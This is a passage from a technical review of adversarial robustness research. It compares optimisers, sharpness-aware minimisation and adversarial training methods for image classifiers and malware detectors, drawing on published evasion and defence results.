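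### The same settings under white-box attack

Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, tested momentum, weight decay and batch size, but not learning rate, under white-box attack. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST until it reached at least 98% accuracy, changing one setting at a time. They then used the Carlini-Wagner attack to search for the smallest L2 change that would make the network classify one digit as each of the others. The attack always succeeded, so they compared networks by the average size of the change required, with a larger change indicating a more robust network.

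To judge which differences were real, the researchers trained 100 networks with the default settings. The average change was 2.28, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 between networks. Momentum had no significant effect, and neither did L1 or L2 penalties on the weights, which act much like weight decay. Larger batches lowered the average change slightly, which matches the direction of the claim that large batches produce less smooth networks.

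The choice of optimiser made more difference:

| Optimiser | Average L2 change needed |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 2.28 |
| Adadelta | 2.27 |
| Adamax | 2.19 |
| Adam | 2.16 |
| Adagrad | 2.12 |
| Nadam | 2.04 |
| RMSProp | 1.98 |

The gap between SGD and RMSProp is ten times the standard deviation, and Ma and colleagues also found an advantage for SGD on seven image datasets. However, Burkard and Lagesse trained only one network with each alternative optimiser, used a single representative image of each digit, and reported no learning rates. Dropout, which randomly removes part of the input during training, had a larger effect than any optimiser. Removing half the pixels raised the average change to 2.63.

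Demontis and colleagues did find that weight decay helped against white-box attacks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST images of eights and nines. Stronger weight decay gave the network smaller input gradients and fewer errors under attack. Burkard and Lagesse do not state how strong their penalties were, and they may have been too weak to show the same effect.

### Mixing optimisers within one system

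Zimmer and Karame kept the optimiser fixed because, they say, earlier work had found that it has "only minimal impact on robustness". That work, *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024), examines a different question, whether an ensemble resists transfer attacks better if its parts use different optimisers.

Andreina and colleagues built systems of three, five or seven networks, each trained on a separate part of CIFAR-10, and averaged their predicted probabilities. In some systems, all the networks shared one optimiser, architecture and learning-rate schedule. In others, the researchers chose one or more of these at random for each network, using a pool of nine optimisers that included SGD, Adam, RMSProp and Rprop. They tuned the learning rate, momentum and weight decay separately for each network. They then tested the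 systems against Common Weakness and two related transfer attacks at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

A linear regression estimated how much each feature of a system contributed to its accuracy under attack. The baseline was an ordinary ensemble.

| Feature of the system | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional network | +2.9 points | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Independent tuning | +34.5 points | 32.6 to 36.4 |
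| Mixed optimisers | −0.1 points | −1.3 to 1.0 |
| Mixed architectures | +0.8 points | −0.4 to 1.9 |
| Mixed schedules | −0.9 points | −2.0 to 0.3 |

The independently tuned networks also differed from the baseline in their training data. Each network in the baseline ensemble trained on the full dataset with publicly available code, while each independently tuned network trained on a separate part. In later experiments by Zimmer and Karame, splitting the data between seven networks raised accuracy under transfer from 0% to 63% without any change to the settings, so the split, rather than the tuning, could account for much of the 34.5-point effect. On FashionMNIST, where the baseline already kept about 94% accuracy under attack, independent tuning had no significant effect.

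SGD and Adam may produce networks that differ in robustness, even though mixing the optimisers had a near-zero effect. The regression counts a system trained entirely with SGD and one trained entirely with Adam as equally uniform. If the SGD system kept 70% accuracy under attack, the Adam system 50% and a half-and-half mixture 60%, the two uniform systems would also average 60%. The estimated effect of mixing would then be zero despite a 20-point gap between the optimisers.

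The uniform systems don't provide the missing comparison either, because they also differed in architecture and schedule. For example, one combined plain SGD with VGG19 and another Adam with DenseNet121. Comparing single models would require the same architecture, data and attack for every optimiser. Andreina and colleagues also tested only transfer attacks, so they could have missed an optimiser's effect on the distance to the decision boundary if it barely changed the direction of the gradients.

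## Sharpness-aware minimisation

The learning rate controls sharpness only indirectly. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which includes sharpness in the training objective, to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Later experiments found that image classifiers trained with SAM also resist very small adversarial perturbations better than those trained with SGD, though far less well than adversarially trained ones.

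### The objective and the update

Let $L(w)$ be the average training loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + e) + \lambda \|w\|_2^2 ,$$

where $e$ is a change to the weights, the radius $\rho$ limits its length, and the last term is ordinary weight decay. The worst loss in the neighbourhood equals $L(w)$ plus the rise from $L(w)$ to that worst value, and the rise is a measure of sharpness.

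SAM approximates the inner maximisation with one gradient step, much as FGSM does for inputs. It computes the gradient $g = \nabla L(w_t)$, moves a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes a second gradient there, and applies that second gradient to the original weights:

$$\hat e = \rho\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla L(w_t + \hat e).$$

The exact derivative would also account for how $\hat e$ changes with $w$. Foret and colleagues drop that part to save time, and including it made the results worse in an initial experiment. SGD, Adam or any other optimiser can use the second gradient in place of the usual one.

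For example, the loss $\frac{1}{2}(4w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ is four times as curved in the first direction as in the second. At weights $(1, 3)$ the gradient is $(4, 3)$, with length 5, so SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves to $(0.6, 2.7)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, SAM first climbs by $0.5 \times (4,3)/5 = (0.4, 0.3)$ to $(1.4, 3.3)$, where the loss is 9.4 instead of 6.5 and the gradient is $(5.6, 3.3)$. It then applies this gradient to the original weights with the same learning rate and moves to $(0.44, 2.67)$. SAM therefore moves 40% further than SGD in the steep direction and 10% further in the shallow one.

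The extra pull does not fade as the weights approach the minimum, because $\hat e$ always has length $\rho$. SAM therefore keeps overshooting near a sharp minimum. If the loss has several minima, SAM is less likely to settle in a sharp one.

Each update takes two forward and backward passes, so SAM needs about twice as much computation per step as SGD. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues trained their SGD networks for up to twice as many epochs, but SAM still did better. On CIFAR-10, for example, a wide residual network with strong data augmentation had a test error of 1.6% with SAM and 2.2% with SGD.

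### From weight changes to input changes

An attacker changes the input and SAM changes the weights, but in the first layer the two can have the same effect. If the layer computes $Wx$, an input change $\delta$ adds $W\delta$ and a weight change $E$ adds $Ex$. The rest of the network cannot distinguish them if

$$W\delta = Ex .$$

For any $\delta$ and any non-zero $x$, the weight change $E = W\delta\, x^{\top} / \|x\|_2^2$ satisfies this equation. Its length, counting all the entries of $E$ as one long vector, is

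$$\|E\| = \frac{\|W\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2} \le \frac{\|W\|\,\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2},$$

where $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm of $W$. So if the loss on $x$ stays low under every weight change up to length $\rho$, it also stays low under every input change up to L2 length $\rho\,\|x\|_2 / \|W\|$.

For instance, let $x = (3, 4)$ and let $W$ multiply the first feature by 1 and the second by 2. The input change $(0.1, 0.1)$ adds $(0.1, 0.2)$ to the layer's output. A weight change with rows $(0.012, 0.016)$ and $(0.024, 0.032)$ adds the same amount, and its length is only about 0.045.

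Conversely, a given $E$ has a matching $\delta$ only if $Ex$ is a combination of the columns of $W$. This always holds when the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has no more units than input features. A traffic detector with 82 features and 100 units in its first layer fails this condition, and most weight changes in that layer match no input change. The robustness argument is unaffected, because it only needs a matching weight change for every input change. However, SAM also trains against some weight changes that no attacker could reproduce by altering the input.

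The argument from this algebra to a robust network has larger gaps. SAM applies one weight change to a whole batch and limits the average loss, while an attacker picks a different $\delta$ for every input. The equivalence also fails for convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so changing those weights cannot reproduce most input changes. Nearly all the experiments on SAM and robustness use convolutional networks.

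In a deeper layer, a weight change imitates a change in that layer's own input, the activations $a_{k-1}$. The earlier layers may have amplified the attacker's change by up to their combined Lipschitz constant. If they can amplify it a hundredfold, the guaranteed input radius shrinks by the same factor. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) bounds this effect for the last hidden layer. An input change of length $\delta$ moves the features there by at most $L\delta/r$ relative to their own length, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the preceding layers and $r$ is the smallest length the features can have.

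### A simplified model of what SAM learns

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, offer a proof in a linear model. One feature equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$) with probability $p$, and a small perturbation cannot flip it. The other $d$ features are noisy and only slightly informative, with mean $\eta$ times the label (this $\eta$ is not the learning rate) and variance 1. With a weight of 1 on each noisy feature, the best weight on the robust feature under standard training is

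$$w^* = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2\eta}.$$

Adversarial training with an L∞ budget $\epsilon < \eta$ replaces $\eta$ with $\eta - \epsilon$, which raises the weight. Wei and colleagues prove that SAM also raises it, and estimate the increase at $\frac{2}{3} w^* \rho^2$ for a small radius $\rho$.

The estimate has the right direction but is too large, because the proof replaces a factor $e^{-w^2/2d}$ with $e^{-w^2}$. Keeping the original factor gives an increase of $w^*\rho^2/(3d)$, which is smaller by a factor of $2d$. With $p = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.1$ and 100 noisy features, standard training gives a weight of 10.99. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.05 doubles it to 21.97, while SAM with a radius of 1 raises it only to 11.02. The model therefore gives little reason to expect SAM to have a large effect in practice, so the case for it depends on the experiments.

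### SAM networks under attack

Wei and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs with SGD, SAM and adversarial training, and attacked the networks with ten-step PGD. The CIFAR-10 results are averages of three runs.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | L∞ 1/255 | L∞ 2/255 | L2 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 51.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% | 56.3% |
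| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial, L∞ 1/255 | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Adversarial, L∞ 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.8% |

SAM with a radius of 0.4 scores 16.5 points higher than SGD at the smallest L∞ budget and 6.7 points higher at the next, with no loss of clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues propose SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy must not fall.

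Their own table weakens that proposal. Adversarial training with a very small L2 budget has almost the same clean accuracy as SAM (94.5% against 94.7%) and four times SAM's accuracy at L∞ 2/255. The trade-off is larger on CIFAR-100, where the same adversarial training is 3.9 points less accurate than SAM on clean images, but its accuracy at 2/255 is still 31.4%, against 6.5% for SAM.

SAM's other advantage is that it only doubles the computation needed for training, while ten-step PGD multiplies it by about eleven. But adversarial training with a single FGSM step also needs just two gradients per update. Despite the risk of catastrophic overfitting, an FGSM-trained network with a tiny perturbation budget would be the natural comparison for SAM at equal computation, but neither Wei and colleagues nor the follow-up study makes it.

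That follow-up, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), adds an evaluation with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 32/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
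| Adversarial, L∞ 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

The gain holds under AutoAttack, so a weak attack does not explain it. The paper's opening comparison, an improvement from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, is between SAM and Adam. Against SGD, the improvement is 14 points instead of 22, because SGD already does much better than Adam, as Ma and colleagues had found.

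The gain also depends on the architecture. With a radius that appears to be 0.1, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9 points on PreActResNet-18, but by only 2.4 points on a wide residual network and 2.9 on a small vision transformer. The CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 0.3 scores 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another, so this figure is unreliable, though the lower value fits the results for neighbouring radii better.

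Neither paper's main experiments test SAM at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. SAM networks would probably retain little accuracy at that budget, because doubling it from 1/255 to 2/255 cut the accuracy of Wei and colleagues' best SAM network from 56.1% to 15.6%. The L2 budget in the AutoAttack tests is also small, allowing an L2 change of 0.125 on a CIFAR-10 image, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows up to 1.74. SAM makes the nearest adversarial examples somewhat more distant, but they remain well within the budgets researchers normally use to compare defences.

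Zhang and colleagues found smaller benefits on two other tasks. In semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel and is closer to object detection than classification is, SAM raised the overlap between predicted and true regions on the VOC2012 dataset from 37.7% to 40.4% under PGD at 1/255. In film-review classification, where the attacker swaps words, SAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%. Word swaps are discrete, like an attacker's changes to malware features, but a pre-trained language model is a very different starting point from a malware detector.

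### Does flatness itself give robustness?

Networks trained with SAM could be more robust because they are flatter, or because of some other effect of the training. Two networks can differ in flatness, as SAM measures it, and still be equally robust. Suppose a network with weights $u$ and $v$ outputs $uvx$, and the correct output for $x = 1$ is 1. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(4, 0.25)$ both give zero loss. With half the squared error as the loss, the worst loss within a radius of 0.1 of the weights is 0.011 for the first pair and 0.081 for the second, so SAM's objective strongly favours the first. Yet both networks compute the same output for every input, so any attack on the input affects them equally.

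Researchers have therefore defined measures that do not change under such rescaling. Walter and colleagues use relative sharpness, which multiplies the curvature by the squared length of the weights. For the output layer of a classifier and a single example, they show that it equals

$$\kappa = \|W_K\|^2 \,\|a_{K-1}\|^2 \sum_j p_j (1 - p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the network assigns to class $j$. The last factor is close to zero whenever the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong.

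Low sharpness can thus come from overconfidence alone. Multiplying the output layer of the hand-worked network by 40 raises $\|W_K\|^2$ by a factor of 1,600, but $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.197 to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. Relative sharpness therefore drops by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{13}$, although no decision changes. The same rescaling stopped FGSM earlier, so overconfidence can cause both a flat loss surface and a masked gradient. SAM's measured gains probably don't come from overconfidence, since they hold under AutoAttack.

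Walter and colleagues prove that flatness guarantees robustness near each point where it is measured, but not beyond. They also follow gradient attacks step by step and find that the attacks tend to move an image from a sharp region into a large, flat one where the network misclassifies it with high confidence. They argue that robustness over a wider area requires the loss to curve sharply as the input leaves the region where real data lie.

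The link between flatness and ordinary accuracy is also poorly supported. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) concludes that even sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling are not good indicators of test accuracy across modern networks. A positive correlation appears in restricted settings, such as residual networks on CIFAR-10 with particular data augmentation, and is much weaker for vision transformers. SAM's largest robustness gains also occur in residual networks on CIFAR-10.

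The evidence is more favourable for flatness of the loss on adversarial examples. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) compared adversarially trained networks using measures of flatness that do not depend on scale. Networks with a flatter adversarial loss kept more of their robustness on new images, and flatness declined as robust overfitting set in. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from 2020, aims for this flatness directly by perturbing inputs and weights in the same training step. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it improved the accuracy of adversarial training under AutoAttack by 1.5 points with an L2 budget and by 0.6 points with an L∞ budget, though clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points with the L∞ budget.

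### Loss surfaces of malware detectors

Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues (2018), in *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, looked for the same association in detectors. They used 34,995 malicious and 19,696 benign Windows programs, each described by 22,761 yes-or-no features that record which system functions it calls. They examined five networks, one trained in the standard way and four trained adversarially, each of the four against a different method of adding features to malware.

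The loss surfaces show how loss varies with a network's weights, not its inputs. For each network, the researchers drew two random directions in weight space and scaled them, layer by layer, to the length of the network's own weights. They then moved the weights along both directions, from −2 to 2 times that length in steps of 0.25, and computed the loss at each of the 289 points. They made one plot for each network using its training data and the adversarial variants from its own training method, and another that added the variants from the other three methods.

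The three most robust networks had flat, smooth surfaces in both plots. The weakest of the adversarially trained networks had a small bump near its trained weights in the first plot. Its surface and that of the network with standard training became chaotic once the other methods' variants were included. However, the plots were not enough to rank the three most robust networks.

The researchers therefore also plotted each network's decisions on a self-organising map, a flat grid that places similar files close together. On these maps, the most robust network had one adversarial variant near the boundary between benign and malicious, the second most robust had about three, and the third had about seven. The weakest adversarially trained network had some variants inside the benign region.

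These plots fit the findings of Stutz and colleagues, but they give little support to SAM as a defence for detectors. Adversarial training produced the flat surfaces, and it could have produced the robustness through a separate mechanism. The plots also move the weights by up to twice their length, much further than SAM does, so they show the broad shape of the loss rather than the local sharpness that SAM reduces. They cover one network per method, and flatness was judged by eye.

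### SAM in detectors

The best-documented use of SAM in a detector is for fake speech. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares plain Adam with SAM built on Adam in seven networks trained to distinguish genuine from synthetic voices. The training data were about 25,000 clean English recordings. The eight test sets added other languages, speech-generation methods absent from the training data, and distortion from phone lines and audio compression. The study measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rate of missed fakes equals the rate of false alarms.

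SAM had the lower average error over three runs in 47 of the 56 comparisons. With SAM, the AASIST detector's error on recordings with transmission effects fell from 8.10% to 4.62%, but the error for two versions of a smaller pre-trained network rose by more than six percentage points on one of the test sets. Sharpness tended to be higher where errors were higher. The correlation ranged from 0.13 on the test set most like the training data to 0.89 on recordings collected from the internet.

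All of these gains were measured on new data. The fake recordings were made to sound like real people, and nobody adjusted them to defeat the detector under test. A detector can get better at detecting recordings from an unfamiliar voice generator and still fail when someone uses its gradient to alter a recording slightly.

No study was found that trains a malware or intrusion detector with SAM and then attacks it. The first-layer argument suits such detectors better than image classifiers because the detectors' first layer is often fully connected. For a program with $n$ features present, $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{n}$, so adding one more feature has the same effect as a weight change of length $\|W_j\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $W_j$ holds the first-layer weights of the added feature. With 100 features present and $\|W_j\| = 1$, that length is 0.1, and a SAM radius of 0.5 covers any five such additions. Malware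 authors can add hundreds of unused function calls, so even a detector for which the argument held exactly would resist only attacks that add few features.

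## Min-max training of malware detectors

Adversarial training can prepare a malware detector for attacks that add hundreds of features, but the result depends heavily on how training searches for additions that fool the detector. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared five search methods on the same network. The best of the trained networks missed at most 35% of malware under any attack tested, and the worst missed up to 99.5%.

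### Searching over yes-or-no features

The data are the Windows programs whose loss surfaces appeared in the last section, each written as a vector $x$ of $m = 22{,}761$ yes-or-no features for the system functions it calls. Removing a call could break the program, so Al-Dujaili and colleagues let the attacker add features but never remove one. The permitted variants of $x$ are

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\bar x \in \{0,1\}^m : \bar x_j \ge x_j \text{ for every } j\}.$$

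A program with 100 features has $2^{22{,}661}$ permitted variants, so nobody can list them. For a batch of $s$ programs, with label 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, the training objective is

$$\min_w \frac{1}{s}\left[\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} \max_{\bar x \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \ell(w; \bar x, 1) + \sum_{i\ \text{benign}} \ell(w; x_i, 0)\right].$$

Benign programs stay as they are, since their authors have no reason to make them look malicious.

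This set of changes has no perturbation budget, so the attacker can add any number of features. If a benign program has all the features of some malicious one, the attacker can make the two feature vectors identical, and no detector can then classify both correctly. A detector that resists all additions can therefore produce false alarms.

Ordinary gradient steps do not fit such inputs. A PGD step might raise a feature from 0 to 0.02, but no program makes a fiftieth of a function call, and rounding returns the feature to 0. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested four inner maximisers that deal with this:

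- Deterministic rounding (dFGSM) takes 50 sign steps of 0.02, keeps every feature between 0 and 1, and finally adds the features that have ended above a fixed threshold.
- Randomised rounding (rFGSM) takes the same steps but draws a separate random threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature.
- Bit gradient ascent (BGA) works with whole features throughout. At each of 50 steps it adds every absent feature whose slope is at least $\|g\|_2/\sqrt{m}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This threshold is the root mean square of the slopes.
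- Bit coordinate ascent (BCA) changes only one feature per step, the one with the most favourable slope.

BGA and BCA can also remove features they added earlier, and they return the highest-loss variant they visited. The two rounding methods return the rounded variant or the original program, whichever has the higher loss.

Suppose four absent features have slopes of 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. The root mean square is 0.41, so BGA adds the first two features in its first step, while BCA adds only the first. The rounding methods use only the signs of the slopes. If the slopes keep their signs for all 50 steps, the first three features reach 1 and both methods add them, however small the third slope is.

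Deterministic and randomised rounding differ when a slope changes sign. A feature whose slope is positive for 30 steps and then negative for 20 climbs to 0.6 and falls back to 0.2. A fixed threshold of 0.5 always excludes it, but randomised rounding adds it one time in five. Randomised rounding can therefore produce different variants of the same program in different epochs, even if the weights barely change.

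### Each training method against each attack

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units each. They used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign programs, with 60% for training and 20% each for validation and testing. They trained the network with Adam for 150 epochs, using a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 16, and kept the weights with the lowest validation loss.

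They trained one network on unmodified programs, one with each of the four maximisers, and one with an older method by Grosse and colleagues, which adds features to raise the network's "benign" output instead of its loss. They then ran every attack against every network. The table gives the evasion rates on 3,800 malicious test programs. These rates include malware that the network misses even without an attack.

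| Training method | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| dFGSM | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| rFGSM | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| BCA | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

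An attack that uses the same method as training barely increases the share of malware that the network misses. The network trained with dFGSM misses 6.4% of malware with or without a dFGSM attack. Training lowers the loss on the variants that its own maximiser finds, and the objective does not include variants that the maximiser never reaches.

A network that resists the attack it was trained on can still be vulnerable to others. The network trained with BCA withstands BCA almost perfectly, but attacks that can add many more features at once evade it more than 90% of the time. BCA adds at most 50 features in 50 steps, so the network never trained on larger changes. The catastrophic overfitting of image networks trained with FGSM is a similar failure.

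The dFGSM and rFGSM attacks differ only in rounding, but the randomised rounding in rFGSM raises the evasion rate against the dFGSM-trained network from 6.4% to 21.1%. The reverse switch has little effect on the rFGSM-trained network, which misses only 7.0% under dFGSM. That network also resists BGA and BCA slightly better than the networks trained on those attacks. However, the Grosse attack evades it 35.0% of the time, so the four maximisers do not find the worst permitted variants.

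### Why randomised rounding did best

Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the success of rFGSM to the number of different variants it produces. Measuring the fraction of all permitted variants that training visits would take too much computation, so they instead counted the distinct malicious vectors presented during training and divided by the number of original programs. They counted the vectors using a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking, with a small chance of error, whether an item has appeared before.

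The next table sets this ratio beside each network's false-alarm rate, its evasion rate averaged over the five attacks, and its highest evasion rate.

| Training method | Distinct variants per program | False alarms | Mean evasion | Highest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 4.0 | 11.8% | 12.1% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 3.5 | 8.2% | 28.9% | 68.4% |
| dFGSM | 2.6 | 9.6% | 32.3% | 99.2% |
| Grosse | 1.6 | 4.3% | 41.2% | 69.3% |
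| BCA | 1.0 | 9.1% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Standard | 1.0 | 8.2% | 88.1% | 99.7% |

Training with rFGSM exposed the network to about four times as many malicious vectors as standard training, and mean evasion falls steadily as this ratio rises. Engineers can track the ratio during training without running an attack.

However, six networks are too few to show that variety causes robustness. The methods also differ in how many features they add and how strongly they increase the loss, and the ratio does not account for where the variants lie, a limitation that Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge. In later experiments on complete Windows files, described below, random variants helped much less than variants chosen to fool the network, so variety alone is not enough.

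The most robust network also has the highest false-alarm rate, 11.8% compared with 8.2% for standard training. A lower alarm threshold might explain a small part of its advantage, but it could hardly explain a fall in mean evasion from 88.1% to 12.1%. More seriously, all six networks raise far more false alarms than most users would tolerate, and it is unknown how the methods would compare at a strict false-alarm rate.

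### The optimiser, the search and the permitted changes

Adversarial training involves three choices that can easily be confused, since two of them involve gradient steps. The outer optimiser, such as SGD or Adam, changes the weights. The inner maximiser, such as rFGSM or BCA, changes the inputs. The third choice is which changes the maximiser may make, for example adding features but not removing them.

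Al-Dujaili and colleagues varied only the inner maximiser. They trained all six networks with Adam, and every attack had to preserve the original features, although the limit of 50 steps restricted BCA to a smaller part of the permitted set. They remark that any variant of gradient descent could solve the outer problem, but they tried only Adam. Their results therefore favour rFGSM over BCA and do not show whether SGD would give a more robust malware detector than Adam.

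The outer optimiser could still matter, since Pang and colleagues found differences of four to six points between SGD and the adaptive methods in adversarial training on images. On malware features, the choice of maximiser changed mean evasion by 67 points. The two figures come from different data and attacks, but an engineer with limited time should probably improve the maximiser before the optimiser.

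### PAD and mixtures of attacks

If a network resists mainly the kind of attack it was trained on, a natural remedy is to train it on several kinds at once. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) does this for Android malware and adds a second network that flags suspicious inputs.

Their maximiser, the stepwise mixture of attacks, computes three candidate moves at every step, using PGD with the gradient normalised in the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. An L1 move concentrates on the feature with the largest slope, much like BCA, while an L∞ move changes all features equally, like the FGSM variants. After rounding each candidate, the maximiser keeps the one with the highest score. Li and colleagues also allow the maximiser to remove some features, because an attacker can hide certain function calls.

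The second network, called the adversary detector, outputs a score $\psi(x)$ that is high for inputs unlike ordinary programs. If this score passes a threshold and the malware detector answers "benign", the system defers the file for further analysis. An attacker must therefore fool both networks, and the maximiser searches for

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(w; x', 1) - \lambda\, \psi(x') ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second score.

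Li and colleagues designed the adversary detector so that $\psi$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. If the loss curves upwards by at most $C$ and $\psi$ by at least $M$, the whole expression is concave whenever $\lambda M > C$. For example, with $C = 6$ and $M = 3$, any $\lambda$ above 2 is enough. The expression then has a single peak that gradient steps can climb towards, whereas ordinary adversarial training can get stuck on a lower one.

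The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. After $T$ steps on $d$ features, Li and colleagues prove that the share of the possible gain still missing is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{T}{d}\, r\right),$$

where $r$ depends on the curvatures and cannot exceed 1. They used 10,000 features, so after 100 steps the bound still allows the search to miss 99% of the possible gain. They also prove convergence of the outer problem for SGD with a particular learning rate, but trained all their networks with Adam. The case for PAD therefore rests mainly on its experiments.

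Those experiments used two collections of Android apps. Drebin has 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps, and Malscan has about 11,600 of each. The table shows the percentage of malicious test apps detected when the attacker knew every part of the defence. "Mixture" is an earlier form of adversarial training that runs three PGD attacks and keeps the strongest result.

| Attack | Drebin, rFGSM training | Drebin, mixture | Drebin, PAD | Malscan, rFGSM training | Malscan, mixture | Malscan, PAD |
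|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 97.5 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| BCA | 47.7 | 87.6 | 93.0 | 9.0 | 77.0 | 89.3 |
| PGD, L1 | 44.5 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 6.0 | 71.7 | 84.9 |
| Mixture, repeated five times | 43.4 | 69.6 | 88.7 | 1.6 | 47.1 | 83.5 |
| Mimicry with 30 benign apps | 66.5 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 39.9 | 52.5 | 53.7 |

Training with rFGSM worked best by a clear margin on Windows programs, but on Malscan it defends poorly against attacks that change few features. BCA evaded the rFGSM-trained network 6.8% of the time on Windows programs and 91% of the time on Malscan. Li and colleagues also ran BCA for 100 steps instead of 50 and let the training attack remove features, so the data was not the only difference. Still, an engineer cannot assume that the best maximiser on one dataset will be the best on another.

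The adversary detector does little without adversarial training. When Li and colleagues attached one to a network with standard training, the repeated mixture evaded the pair almost every time. PAD's advantage must come from training both networks against the attack, though the comparison does not show how much of it is due to the new mixture and how much to the second network.

Mimicry remains a problem for every defence in the table. The attacker tries copying features from each of 30 benign apps in turn, and needs only the detector's outputs. The attack exploits the limit described earlier, that malware with enough benign features is hard to distinguish from a benign app. Giving adversarial examples ten times more weight in the malware detector's loss raised PAD's result on Drebin from 74.3% to 85.3%. However, its F1 score on unmodified apps, which reflects both missed malware and false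 alarms, fell from roughly 90% to 78%.

PAD also raises the false alarm rate compared with standard training, from 0.45% to 2.36% on Drebin and from 2.73% to 8.58% on Malscan. Li and colleagues report that overall accuracy falls by at most 2.16 points, but this understates the added work for anyone who has to investigate the alarms.

### From altered features to working apps

Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested only feature vectors. Li and colleagues also rebuilt apps from the altered vectors for three of their strongest attacks, and succeeded for nearly all the malicious test apps in Drebin and about 90% of those in Malscan.

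Some of the rebuilt apps no longer worked properly. Li and colleagues tested 100 apps from each collection with a tool that feeds apps random input, and compared their behaviour before and after the changes. On Drebin, 80 of the unmodified apps ran normally, but only 65 to 68 did so after an attack. On Malscan, the number fell from 76 to between 58 and 65. Evasion rates measured on feature vectors therefore overstate how often an attacker would succeed with a working app. The tests may also have missed some damage, because random input might never trigger an app's malicious behaviour.

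On the rebuilt apps, as on features, PAD remained effective against two of the attacks and had limited success against mimicry. It did about as well as Microsoft's scanner, better than McAfee, Symantec and Comodo, and worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32. The attacker knew PAD's features but not those of the commercial scanners, so the test was harder for PAD.

Some robustness should carry over, because when one change to an app forces others, the attacker can reach fewer vectors than the training search allows. A detector that resists the worst vector in the larger set must also resist the worst in the smaller one. This holds only if the training search finds the worst vector, and the results for BCA and mimicry show that a search can miss it by a wide margin.

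### Training on whole Windows files

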